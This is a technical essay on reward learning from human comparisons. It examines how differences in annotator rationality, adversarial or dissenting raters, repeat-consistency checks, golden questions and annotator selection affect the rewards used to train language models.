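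These figures are upper limits on what a developer can gain, because they assume that the constants are known. Estimating them uses some of the data. In simulations with 25,000 comparisons among 200 items, Shejole and colleagues increased the number of annotators from 500 to 8,000, which reduced each annotator's answers from 50 to about three. Every method became less accurate, including those that fit a constant for each annotator. A developer with many annotators and few answers from each may have to accept the loss or fit constants to groups instead, such as one for specialists and another for everyone else.

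### Annotators who tend to pick the worse option

Negative values of β do more damage because the argument that the order is preserved no longer holds. Liu, Lu and Sun cite work that found irrational labels in real datasets. Such labels don't have to come from adversaries, since an annotator who misreads the instructions and always marks the worse answer also has a negative β.

If adversaries are a minority and have the same strength as everyone else, pooling still gives the right order but shrinks the gaps. With 20 percent adversaries, the share of correct choices can't exceed 80 percent, and no fitted gap can exceed log 4, or about 1.4.

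Adversaries who are more consistent than the honest annotators are harder to deal with. Suppose 60 percent of annotators are honest, with β = 0.5, and 40 percent are adversaries, with β = −1. The average β is −0.1, so the pooled majority favours the worse option on close pairs. When the gap is large, nearly all honest annotators choose the better option and nearly all adversaries choose the worse one, so the majority favours the better option. The better option gets 48.1 percent of the choices at a gap of 1, 48.6 percent at 2 and 53.6 percent at 4.

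This can even produce a cycle. If C, A and B have rewards of 0, 2 and 4, majorities prefer C to A, A to B, and B to C. Someone who saw these results would probably conclude that the annotators wanted different things, although they all perceive the same rewards. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards still rank the options correctly, but by a very narrow margin. Without the comparisons of B with C, the fitted order reverses.

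The last row of the table shows why plain Bradley–Terry failed in the simulations where Shejole and colleagues drew constants evenly between −1 and 1. With 500 annotators, the average constant is typically only about 0.03 from zero and is as likely to be negative as positive. The pooled data therefore contain almost no signal, and the little they contain may be reversed.

### How errors about people become errors in the reward

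Ignoring differences in β is one of many ways a model of human choice can be wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in such a model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They studied demonstrations rather than comparisons, and measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the actual and assumed distributions of people's choices.

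Their first result, a negative one, is that for any task with a continuous range of actions and any set of demonstrations, there could be a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The person behaves as assumed, except that when θ is almost 0 they are a billion times more likely to pick from a tiny interval around the one number the researcher observed. The interval can be so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, but the observed number is now strong evidence that θ is almost 0, regardless of what it would suggest under the assumed model.

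Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider such cases unlikely in practice because the person's quirk has to coincide with the data. Unequal rationality changes the slope of a smooth curve, so it can't single out particular labels as such a quirk does.

Their second result is more relevant here. It requires the logarithm of the choice probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards at a rate of at least some c > 0. On average over datasets,

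squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL(actual choices, assumed choices).

With unlimited data, the assumed model's average loss is a convex function of the reward, with curvature at least c. At the true reward, this loss therefore exceeds its minimum by at least c/2 times the squared error. It also exceeds the lowest loss any model could achieve by exactly the KL divergence. Since the assumed model's minimum can't be below that lowest loss, the squared error is at most 2/c times the KL divergence. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan require concavity of both the actual and the assumed choices. Pooled choices from a careful and a careless annotator do not always satisfy this, but the argument for unlimited data needs it only for the assumed model. The logistic curve satisfies it as long as the reward gaps are bounded.

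For the two annotators who judge every pair, the bound is nearly exact. At a true gap of 1, assuming β = 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.0085, and the curvature is at least 0.167 between the true and the fitted gap, so the error is at most 0.32. The actual error is 0.31. In the reversal example, the bound allows an error of about 3.3 in the rewards of A and B taken together, and the actual error is 2.2. Since the true rewards of A and B differ by only 1, the bound cannot rule out a reversal. The bound also weakens quickly for easy comparisons, because the curvature with β = 1 falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to less than 0.007 at a gap of 5.

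Hong, Bhatia and Dragan tested how error in the human model relates to error in the inferred reward, using small grid worlds and Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Their simulated players underestimated randomness, neglected the future or were still learning the game. In each case, small errors in the human model went with small errors in the reward. They then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. As the researchers moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal player towards this imitation, the reward error fell along with the model error, without sudden jumps. Only the agreement at the end was guaranteed, because by then the assumed model was identical to the imitation.

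*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports a less reassuring result. It compares inference using the correct kind of irrationality with inference that always assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10. The wrong assumption harmed inference far more than the irrationalities themselves did, both in randomly generated tasks and in a driving simulation. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. Under the default model, this choice implies that the larger reward can't be worth much more. The two papers are compatible because a bound that grows with the error in the model permits large inference errors when the model is badly wrong. However, the default model had both the wrong kind of behaviour and a very high β, so the result does not show how much of the harm came from the constant β.

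### What reaches the trained model

The distance between two sets of rewards is an imperfect measure of harm, because a wrong β shared by all annotators can count as a large error in the bound even though retuning τ removes it completely. Only errors that remain after the developer chooses the best τ matter for the trained language model.

The fitted gaps between rewards are still smaller than the true ones. The next table uses the gaps fitted to the pooled data from the careful and the careless annotator. In it, a language model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, and the developer wants the result that the true rewards would produce with τ = 1.

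| True gap | Better answer, intended | With τ = 1.31 | With τ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 87% |
| 2 | 88% | 80% | 94% |
| 4 | 98% | 89% | 98% |

With the higher τ, the trained model gets the close pair right but gives the much worse answer 11 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. The lower τ corrects that but pushes the model too far on close pairs, where the difference matters least. Best-of-n sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the responses. Dong and colleagues extend their analysis to DPO, which still has the problem because the same inconsistencies between pooled comparisons limit how well the trained model can fit those comparisons.

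Differences between subjects remain whatever the value of τ, as they did between written and spoken answers. With the programmers and general annotators, the reward model estimates a true gap of 1 as 3 on programming questions and 0.5 on the others. Setting τ = 3 makes the model give the better answer the intended 73 percent of the time on programming but only 54 percent elsewhere. Setting τ = 0.5 gives 73 percent elsewhere but 99.8 percent on programming, so the model almost never gives an answer that people consider only slightly worse. A developer who knows which group judged which subject can use a different τ for each, or rescale the rewards within each subject before training.

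If the fitted rewards rank two answers in the wrong order, no positive τ can correct it, because training always shifts probability towards the answer with the higher fitted reward. The shift is larger when τ is low and smaller when τ is high, because a high τ keeps the model close to its starting point. Best-of-n sampling also picks the wrong answer whenever these two are the leading candidates. Using a separate τ for each subject doesn't help with the fast code and the clear explanation either, because both answer the same question and so share the same τ.

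Wasting information adds random error to the rewards used to train the model. A higher τ limits the harm by weakening the influence of all rewards, including accurate ones. Unlike the distortions, this error shrinks as developers collect more comparisons, as long as the average β is positive.

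## Telling an unreliable annotator from one who disagrees

An annotator's fitted rationality parameter falls when the annotator is careless, but also when they want something that the shared reward leaves out. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for the effects of inattention, unclear guidelines and slips, and "signal" for disagreement on tasks that make people draw on their own beliefs and experience. The risk of confusing the two is greatest on contested subjects, where some developers apply reliability models. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) addresses conflicting labels on controversial topics. It assumes one true preference lies behind them and allows for annotators whose labels are noisy or "adversarial".

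### A minority that looks like spam

Suppose annotators make equally many comparisons between answers about recipes and between answers about politics. Four fifths of them share the same preferences. The rest agree with this majority about recipes but have the opposite preferences about politics. Every annotator has β = 2 and sees a gap of 1 between the two answers in every pair, so each chooses the answer they prefer 88 percent of the time.

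A developer now fits one shared reward and a separate constant for each annotator. The majority makes most of the comparisons, so the shared reward follows its preferences. The table shows the result and includes two other kinds of annotator for comparison.

| Annotator | Picks the higher-reward answer on recipes | Picks the higher-reward answer on politics | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 88% | 88% | 2 |
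| Opposed on politics only | 88% | 12% | 0 |
| Opposed on both topics | 12% | 12% | −2 |
| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 0 |

An annotator who opposes the majority only on politics picks the higher-reward answer half the time overall, so the fit gives them the same rationality parameter as someone who answers at random. But if the developer asks the same question twice, this annotator's two answers match 79 percent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), as often as a majority member's, while a random annotator's match 50 percent of the time.

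The mistake changes whose preferences the reward model learns. With separate constants, the fitted gap on political pairs is 1 in the majority's favour, the same as if the minority had not taken part. With a single constant of 2, the gap is 0.49, because only 73 percent of the pooled choices favour the majority's answer. Averaging everyone's actual rewards gives a gap of 0.6. If a language model starts out equally likely to give either answer and τ is 1, after training it gives the majority's political answer 73 percent of the time with separate constants and 62 percent with a single one. Separate constants also remove the minority's influence on recipes, where it agrees with everyone else and answers just as carefully.

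People who oppose the majority on both topics fare worse. Their constant is negative, so the algorithm reverses their votes, and each answer they give strengthens the rewards they oppose. The model also fits their choices perfectly, so a developer who looks for a poor fit will find nothing wrong.

The model poorly fits annotators who differ only on politics. It predicts that they will pick the higher-reward answer 50 percent of the time on every topic, but they pick it 12 percent of the time on politics and 88 percent of the time on other topics. Ten comparisons on each topic would usually be enough to show this difference. The developer has to know which topics to separate, though, and a preference for brevity or a dislike of flattery may affect choices on all of them.

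### Asking the same question twice

Repeat consistency is useful here because it doesn't depend on a shared reward. If an annotator gives matching answers to a pair with probability q, the size of β times that person's own reward gap is

log[(1 + √(2q − 1)) / (1 − √(2q − 1))].

This is 2 when q is 79 percent and 0 when q is 50 percent. With 18 repeated questions like those in the example, a test at the 5 percent level would have an 84 percent chance of detecting that the minority member is more consistent than a coin-flipper.

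The developer should swap the positions of the two answers when repeating a question. Otherwise, an annotator who always picks the answer on the left would appear perfectly consistent. With the positions swapped, that annotator's repeat consistency drops to 0.

An annotator who answers the same question differently the second time isn't always careless. With β = 2 and a reward gap of 0.1 between the two responses, a careful annotator's two answers match 50.5 percent of the time. The repeated questions should therefore include pairs on which the annotator probably has a clear preference. A developer who uses the majority's rewards to pick those pairs may pick the wrong ones for an annotator who disagrees with the majority.

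High repeat consistency shows that an annotator's choices have a stable basis, but that basis may be a mistake. For example, a person who cannot check a drug dose may pick the friendlier answer every time. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with words such as "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent and share the same values, in which case the developer should rewrite the instructions instead of training a personalized reward model.

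Annotators can also review their own earlier answers. *VariErr NLI* (2024) tested this on a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labeled 500 items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, and explained each label. They later judged whether their own and each other's labels and explanations made sense. Self-review identified errors in 188 items, while review by the other annotators led to rejections in 258. A developer who treated every rejection by other annotators as an error would therefore discard some labels that the annotators who gave them still defend.

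### Scale and taste in economics

Economists met the same problem in surveys of consumer choice. They usually describe people by the weights they put on a product's attributes, such as price and quality. People may differ in taste, so that one cares more about price and another about quality. They may also differ in scale, a positive number that multiplies all of a person's weights. A person with a small scale chooses more randomly. Giving all annotators the same reward but each a separate positive β amounts to assuming that they differ only in scale.

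Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, combined scale differences and taste differences in one model. They fitted it to ten datasets of choices about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards, and compared it with a model that had only scale differences and with the standard model, in which tastes follow a normal distribution. On two criteria that penalize extra parameters, the combined model did best in seven datasets and the scale-only model in the other three. Scale differences seemed to matter more for medical decisions and phones than for pizza or holidays, which Fiebig and colleagues tentatively attribute to the complexity of the choice.

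Hess and Rose reject this interpretation in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* They accept that people probably differ in scale, but argue that choices reveal only the product of scale and taste. Models that include scale may fit better simply because they allow more flexible distributions of that product.

Three annotators illustrate the point. Their choices imply the following weights on accuracy and brevity:

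| Annotator | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 2 | −1 |

Ben may have the same tastes as Ana but twice as much noise, or he may be equally careful but care half as much about both qualities. No number of choices can show which is true. Cleo must differ from Ana in taste, because multiplying by a positive scale can't turn a liking for brevity into a dislike. Choices can therefore prove that two annotators differ in taste if the ratios between their weights differ, but not that they differ in scale.

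Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show that when a model uses a single scale parameter to explain all correlation among people's weights, correlated preferences can look like differences in randomness. Anglers who care more than average about the stock of fish at a site also tend to care more about its scenery, and such a model would make these anglers appear to choose less randomly. In the same way, annotators who care about both accuracy and clear sources would look more rational than those who care little about either. To conclude that only scale varies, a researcher would have to test the model against one that allows every pattern of correlation. Even if the test finds no difference, Hess and Train note, the data may be too weak to reveal one.

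Reward learning has made the problem worse by dropping the economists' assumption that the scale is always positive. Under that assumption, a reversed preference has to count as a difference in taste. Liu, Lu and Sun, who based their reward model on the one by Fiebig and colleagues, let the scale fall to zero or below and interpret such values as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. Their model would treat a person like Cleo on every attribute as an adversary, whereas the economists' model would treat that person as a dissenter.

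The main criticism by Hess and Rose does not apply to models that, like this one, tie scale to measured traits. But they warn that unmodelled differences in taste can still appear as differences in scale in such models, so the age coefficients from PRISM may reflect either.

Repeating questions can't show whether Ben is noisy or cares little, because his answers would match equally often in either case. But it does separate two parts of what economists call scale. A person has a small scale if factors outside the model strongly influence their choices. Some of these factors are stable, such as a liking for humour that the model leaves out, and others change from moment to moment. Only the changing factors make a person answer the same question differently.

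### Where inconsistency lies

If inconsistency were a fixed trait of certain people, developers could screen annotators once and be done with it. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the researchers kept only the assignments on which all three models agreed. For each annotator and theme with at least five ratings, they calculated

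inconsistency = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally many ratings drawn at random from the same annotator.

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Dividing by the annotator's own variance keeps people from looking inconsistent just because they use the whole scale. The measure does not use other annotators' ratings, so it does not penalize disagreement.

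The researchers then tried to predict 2,216 of these ratios, from 97 annotators, using race, sex, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and several psychological measures. None had a clear effect, and the largest coefficient, for being female, was only 0.044. Differences between themes accounted for about half of the remaining variance (0.036) and differences between annotators for about a ninth (0.008). Neither explained the rest (0.026). The annotators' average ratios formed a continuous range, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

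These figures fit a constant that varies by topic better than one fixed for each person, but the measure is rough. Someone who always rates a mild request at 10 and a severe one at 90 is consistent, yet gets a high ratio in a theme that contains both. Some themes probably contain a wider range of requests than others, so part of the variance between themes may come from the requests rather than the people.

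Pairs of requests with nearly the same meaning provide a more direct test. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. Across three such pairs, 16.7 percent of 281 paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The share was 24 percent for the reactor pair, 22 percent for a pair about security research and 5 percent for a pair about the education of bank executives. The same annotators were much less consistent on the technical requests, but nearly everyone rated the bank questions close to 0, which left little room for differences.

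PRISM contains some exact repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues found 136 pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart. In 44 of these, the prompt, answer and model were identical, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave 10, 50 and 100 to the same friendly reply to "Hello". The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", a political science term for answers people give without holding an opinion. In another 14, they thought the annotator had formed a preference on the spot. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

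The 44 cases don't show how common such changes are, because the researchers selected them for their large differences. The classification also depends on the researchers' view of which replies a person could plausibly care about. But non-attitudes matter for both explanations of disagreement. The person who scored the greeting three ways may be neither careless in general nor in disagreement with the majority, and may have no preference about that greeting for a reward model to learn.

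Ghafouri and colleagues report that traits also explained little of the inconsistency in PRISM, although Liu, Lu and Sun had found that age and other traits predicted the constants they fitted to PRISM. If traits predict how closely people follow the shared reward but not how consistent their own choices are, the fitted constants probably reflect people's tastes more than how carefully they answer. The two studies measured different things in different ways, so this is only suggestive.

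Screening by internal consistency can also change whose views count. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority verdict on whether each request was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some close verdicts would change with any random half, and the simulation did not include one for comparison. Still, a developer who removed the less consistent annotators would get a stricter reward model as well as a less noisy one.

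Disagreement between people may be more stable than these lapses suggest. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), which presents a statistical framework for human labelling, reports a case study in which disagreement came less from ambiguous items than from lasting differences between annotators. Certain pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed. People can hold lasting differences of opinion and still waver on particular questions.

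### Differences in how people use a rating scale

Annotators who give scores can also differ without disagreeing or being careless. One person gives a decent answer 60 and another gives it 85. *PEBS* models the score that rater j gives to an answer as

score = a_j × reward + b_j + noise,

where the reward comes from a shared model, the slope a_j shows how many points the rater gives per unit of reward, and the offset b_j is the rater's baseline.

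Few people give enough ratings to estimate both their slope and their offset well, so the method pulls each estimate towards the average of all raters. Rater j's estimated slope gets the weight t²/(t² + V_j), where t² is the variance of true slopes between raters and V_j is the error variance of the estimate. If the two variances are equal, the result lies halfway between the rater's estimated slope and the average. More ratings reduce V_j and move the result towards the rater's estimated slope. The method adjusts offsets in the same way.

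For 1,394 PRISM participants, fitting a separate line to each person, with a pull towards the average, reduced the typical error in predicting held-out scores from 25.5 points to 23.3, or 8.6 percent, compared with one line for everybody. Without the pull, the error was 23.7. When the method learned only from earlier ratings and predicted later ones, the error still fell by 7.6 percent, so people's habits in using the scale persist at least for the duration of the study. Adjusting only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5 percent, so most of the benefit came from differences in baseline. Of six background traits, only gender was detectably related to the offset, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation.

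These differences hardly matter when the same person compares two answers, because the offset cancels and a positive slope does not change which answer scores higher. The method therefore left the share of correctly predicted preferences unchanged at 68.3 percent. Offsets do matter if a developer compares one person's score for A with another person's score for B, because a generous rater can make the worse answer look better.

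The slope is not a rationality parameter, because a rater's reliability depends on the slope divided by the noise. A rater with a slope of 20 and noise with a standard deviation of 10 points ranks two answers as reliably as one who uses a narrow part of the scale, with a slope of 4 and noise of 2 points. A small slope can also come from unusual tastes, and *PEBS* attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in what raters value. After the estimates were pulled towards the average, only one rater had a negative slope. Few PRISM participants therefore seem to oppose the shared reward on everything, although the adjustment may have hidden some who do.

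The pull towards the average made predictions worse for 28 percent of raters. It is strongest for those with few ratings, so if members of a minority contribute fewer ratings, the method will make them look more like the majority than they are.

### Test questions with known answers

Many companies mix test questions, known as golden questions, into annotators' work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats an annotator's β as a level of effort that the annotator chooses in response to pay. The company cannot see this effort, but it can pay a bonus to annotators who do well on the test questions.

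If annotators' effort were fixed, the chance of giving the bonus to the wrong annotators would fall exponentially as the number of test questions n grew. But annotators can respond to a more accurate test by doing just enough to pass, which keeps many close to the threshold. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that the variance in who gets the bonus then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4.

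They conclude that test questions should have nearly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. To find such questions, they select the pairs on which an existing reward model is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they examined, the model's choices matched the human labels for over 90 percent of the most confident tenth of pairs. In an experiment with 90 online workers, they compared these golden questions with explicit instructions such as "Please select the first option." With both kinds of test, workers who passed did better on the remaining questions than those who failed, but the difference was larger with the golden questions.

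A question that divides careful people 50 to 50 cannot help identify unreliable annotators, since a thoughtful answer looks the same as a random one. A question with a near-unanimous answer can also mislead. The reward model makes high-confidence predictions where most annotators agree, but on questions of taste or politics this confidence only reflects what most of them want, so an annotator who answers differently may be reliable and simply disagree.

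If the company uses ten golden questions, each with a gap of 3, a majority member with β = 2 gets all ten right 98 percent of the time. If one question is about politics, where the minority feels as strongly in the other direction, a minority member gets all ten right only 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for someone who flips a coin. The company would dismiss both, and its next reward model would make even more confident predictions about politics.

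Developers can avoid this by testing annotators only on factual questions, such as whether an answer contains an arithmetic mistake. These show whether annotators read carefully, but not whether they have a settled opinion on anything else. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that inconsistencies persist even among people who pass attention checks.

### What a dataset has to record

To tell unreliable annotators from dissenters, researchers need a dataset with some repeated questions, some questions that several people answer, and a code that links each person's answers. The table shows what these records and a test on matters of fact would reveal about the annotators in the example.

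| Annotator | Agrees with own earlier answer | Agrees with a majority member | Agrees with another of the same kind | Factual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority member | 79% | 79% | 79% | passes |
| Opposed on politics only | 79% | 79% on recipes, 21% on politics | 79% | passes |
| Opposed on both topics | 79% | 21% | 79% | passes |
| Deliberately reverses every answer | 79% | 21% | 79% | fails |
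| Coin-flipper | 50% | 50% | 50% | fails |

Without a code for each person, the developer cannot calculate any of these figures. The code can be random, so it need not reveal anyone's name.

Overlap between annotators can partly replace repeated questions. If two people both depart from the majority on politics but agree with each other 79 percent of the time, they are not answering at random. Overlap doesn't help with someone whose tastes nobody else in the dataset shares, and only repeated questions can show that such a person is consistent. Unlike repeats and overlap, the factual test can distinguish a person with opposite values from one who misread the instructions and marks the worse answer each time, because only the second person gets the facts wrong.

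Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. This works when each annotator does hundreds of items. PRISM has only about 28 comparisons per person, so 18 repeats would increase the work by almost two thirds. A developer could instead ask everyone one or two repeated questions and estimate repeat consistency for each topic, or for groups of people who depart from the majority in the same way. This would show whether a group with a fitted β near 0 is guessing or has preferences that the shared reward leaves out, though it would not identify individual spammers.

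## Whether less consistent annotators are worth asking

A developer who has estimated how consistent each annotator is can use the estimates to decide whom to ask next. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) reports that asking a comparatively irrational annotator is often more informative than asking a more consistent one. This is true under some conditions, but they are narrower than "often" suggests.

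### What mistakes can teach

Suppose A is slightly better than B. An annotator who never makes mistakes picks A every time, and would do the same if A were far better, so the developer learns only which option is better. A less consistent annotator sometimes picks B, and the developer can tell from how often this happens that the gap is small.

Barnett and colleagues turn this idea into a rule for choosing annotators. The learner's belief is a probability distribution over possible rewards. Given a pair of options, the learner calculates how likely each annotator is to give each of the two answers. For each annotator, it updates its belief on each possible answer by Bayes' theorem and averages the errors of the updated beliefs. It then asks the annotator for whom this average is lowest. The rule accounts only for the next question and assumes that the developer already knows every annotator's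 β.

The table uses a small example to show how the best choice depends on the belief. It gives the expected squared error of the learner's best guess about the gap before and after one answer.

| What the learner believes | Before asking | After asking an annotator with β = 5 | After asking an annotator with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better, by 0.5 or by 3 | 1.56 | 1.50 | 1.31 |
| The gap is 3, but either option may be the better one | 9.00 | 0.00 | 1.63 |

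In the first row the order is already known, so an annotator who nearly always confirms it adds little information. In the second row only the order is unknown, and the more consistent annotator identifies it almost without error. Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern for normally distributed beliefs. A high β was best when the belief was very wide or centred on a gap of zero, and a β of about 1 was best for some narrow beliefs that clearly favoured one option.

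They also prove that the belief converges to the true reward if pairs are random and every annotator's β is positive and finite. On average, each answer counts against a wrong reward function by the KL divergence between the choice probabilities under the true reward and under the wrong one. If an annotator never errs, this divergence is zero for any pair that the wrong reward function orders correctly, so that pair cannot rule the function out. The theorem does not show which annotators make the belief converge fastest.

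### Where the information peaks

Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown number, makes the claim exact. Let Δ be the gap and p = σ(βΔ) the chance of choosing the better option. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to Δ is β(1 − p) if the annotator chooses the better option and −βp otherwise. The information in one answer is the average of its square:

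p × β²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × β²p² = β²p(1 − p).

With N answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1 divided by the square root of N times this number.

A higher β increases the first factor, β², but pushes p(1 − p) towards zero. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives

βΔ × tanh(βΔ/2) = 2,

so the information peaks where βΔ is about 2.4. An annotator at the peak chooses the better option about 92 percent of the time. The next table shows the information for a gap of 2.

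| β | Better option chosen | Information about the gap | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.021 | 780 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.049 | 330 |
| 1.2 | 92% | 0.110 | 150 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.071 | 230 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.022 | 720 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 0.001 | 14,100 |

The last figure is only a rough guide, because an annotator with β = 5 errs about once in 22,000 answers at this gap.

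A less consistent annotator can therefore be the better source only if the more consistent one is right more than 92 percent of the time. In the earlier examples, the careful annotator has β = 3 and the careless one has β = 0.5. The careless annotator reveals more about the size of the gap only when the gap exceeds about 1.7, and at that point the careful one is right 99.4 percent of the time. For smaller gaps, the careful annotator reveals more about the size and is also right more often.

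Comparisons of language-model answers are often not that easy. Agreement rates among the researchers who compared summaries implied a βΔ of about 1.2 on the hardest comparisons and 2.1 on the easiest, both below the peak. An annotator with twice their β would give about 1.7 times as much information about the gap on the hardest comparisons, but only 0.6 times as much on the easiest.

The developer also has to know β to use the mistakes, because an error rate determines only β times the gap. If all the answers come from one person, retuning τ can correct for a wrong β. But a rule that switches between annotators can combine gaps measured in different units.

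### The restaurant simulation

Barnett and colleagues tested their rule on a simulated restaurant recommender. The reward was a weighted sum of a restaurant's cleanliness, its spiciness and whether it catered for vegans, with each weight between −10 and 10. The 21 simulated annotators had β values spaced evenly from 0 to 4. In each of 100 runs, the learner asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. The rule produced more accurate beliefs than always asking the annotator with the highest β, asking one at random, or always asking the one with β = 1. On average, a learner using the rule chose annotators with a high β at first, to learn which restaurant was better, and annotators with a lower β later, to learn by how much.

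The simulation shows that an annotator who errs only on fairly close calls can be more useful than one who almost never errs, but it is weak evidence for seeking out crowdworkers who get a fifth of their comparisons wrong. Cleanliness and spiciness ran from 1 to 10, so typical reward gaps were around 20 to 30. At a gap of 25, even the least consistent annotator apart from the one who chose at random (β = 0.2) chooses the better restaurant 99.3 percent of the time.

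### When the order is enough

If the developer only wants to know which of two options, A or B, is better, the more consistent annotator is always at least as good. Suppose the developer collects a fixed number of answers and declares A better if A gets at least a chosen number of votes. Raising β makes votes for A more likely if A is better and less likely if B is better, so both kinds of wrong verdict become rarer, whatever the threshold or the size of the gap. At a gap of 0.2, for example, the majority of 25 answers is wrong 27 percent of the time with β = 1.2 and less than 1 percent of the time with β = 5. To use this method, the developer needs to know that β is positive but not its value.

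The order of the rewards is enough for best-of-n sampling, but training with a KL penalty and comparing average rewards also depend on the sizes of the gaps. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* describes a program that recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications, benchmarks and theory have relevance 8, 5 and 1. One conference has 80 percent applications and 20 percent theory, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20 percent applications and 80 percent benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications had a relevance of 6, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be the better recommendation, even though the order of the three types would be the same. A developer who compares two language models by their average reward over many prompts has the same problem, because one model may win on most prompts by a little and lose on the rest by a lot.

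In this example the program can consult three professors, with β of 0, 0.01 and 50. The paper points out that the professor with β = 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50, because only a noisy annotator's mistakes reveal the size of a gap. The formula supports this, but the advantage is useless in practice. On the gap of 3 between applications and benchmarks, the noisy professor is right 50.7 percent of the time, and measuring the gap to within a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 of that professor's answers, compared with about 20 from a professor with β = 0.8.

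The proposed system decides at every step whether to recommend a conference or consult a professor. Unlike the rule of Barnett and colleagues, it plans several steps ahead and weighs the value of an answer against the reward lost by asking. In simulations with 20 versions of the task, 25 runs of each and 1,000 steps per run, it earned the most reward and learned the relevance scores most accurately. The baselines that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped were a weak comparison, because they estimated relevance only from the answers of the professor with β = 0.01. In a fairer test, the same planner consulted a random professor each time it asked a question, and it earned less than when it could choose. Since two of the three professors answered at random or nearly so, this result shows the benefit of avoiding them, not of seeking out less consistent annotators.

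### Experts on some questions

Daniels-Koch and Freedman had earlier tested the simpler policy of always asking the annotator with the highest β, in a setting where β depends on the question. They trained simulated robots on two standard tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and walking. Each of four artificial annotators was an expert in one region of possible behaviour, with a β close to 1 inside that region and falling towards 0 outside it.

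| Choice of annotator | Pole balancing, final reward | Walking, final reward |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β for the question | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over five runs. The improvement is clear on walking but less certain on pole balancing, where the runs varied widely. The policy probably worked well because the other annotators were often close to guessing, where the information formula gives values far below its peak.

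Choosing the best annotator doesn't help when no annotator has the expertise to make a comparison, for example when the two clips come from different areas. So Daniels-Koch and Freedman also tried comparing similar clips. This alone reduced the reward on pole balancing to 580, possibly because comparing very similar clips provides little information. Favouring pairs of similar clips for which several reward models made different predictions gave rewards of 794 on pole balancing and 939 on walking.

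The selection program received the exact β of every annotator for every question. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge that this is not feasible with people, whose expertise a developer would have to estimate.

### Choosing the pair as well as the annotator

Barnett and colleagues used random pairs to isolate the effect of choosing annotators. A developer who can also choose the pairs needs inconsistent annotators much less, because a consistent annotator becomes informative when the options are close in value.

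Suppose everyone values each unit of clarity at 2 and each unit of speed at 1. The developer knows the first value and wants to learn the second. One answer is one unit clearer, and the other is two units faster, so their rewards are equal and every annotator chooses each half the time. The information each choice gives about the value of speed is β²p(1 − p) times the square of the difference in speed, or β² × ¼ × 4 = β². This is 25 for an annotator with β = 5 and 1.44 for one with β = 1.2, so a choice by the more consistent annotator is about 17 times as informative.

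The developer doesn't know in advance which pairs are balanced, but can choose pairs that are closer to balanced as the estimates improve. With enough varied pairs, even the choices of an annotator who never makes mistakes would reveal how much speed is worth relative to clarity. Only the overall scale would remain unknown, and τ can absorb that. The strategy fails if the options cannot vary in this way, as with the three types of paper.

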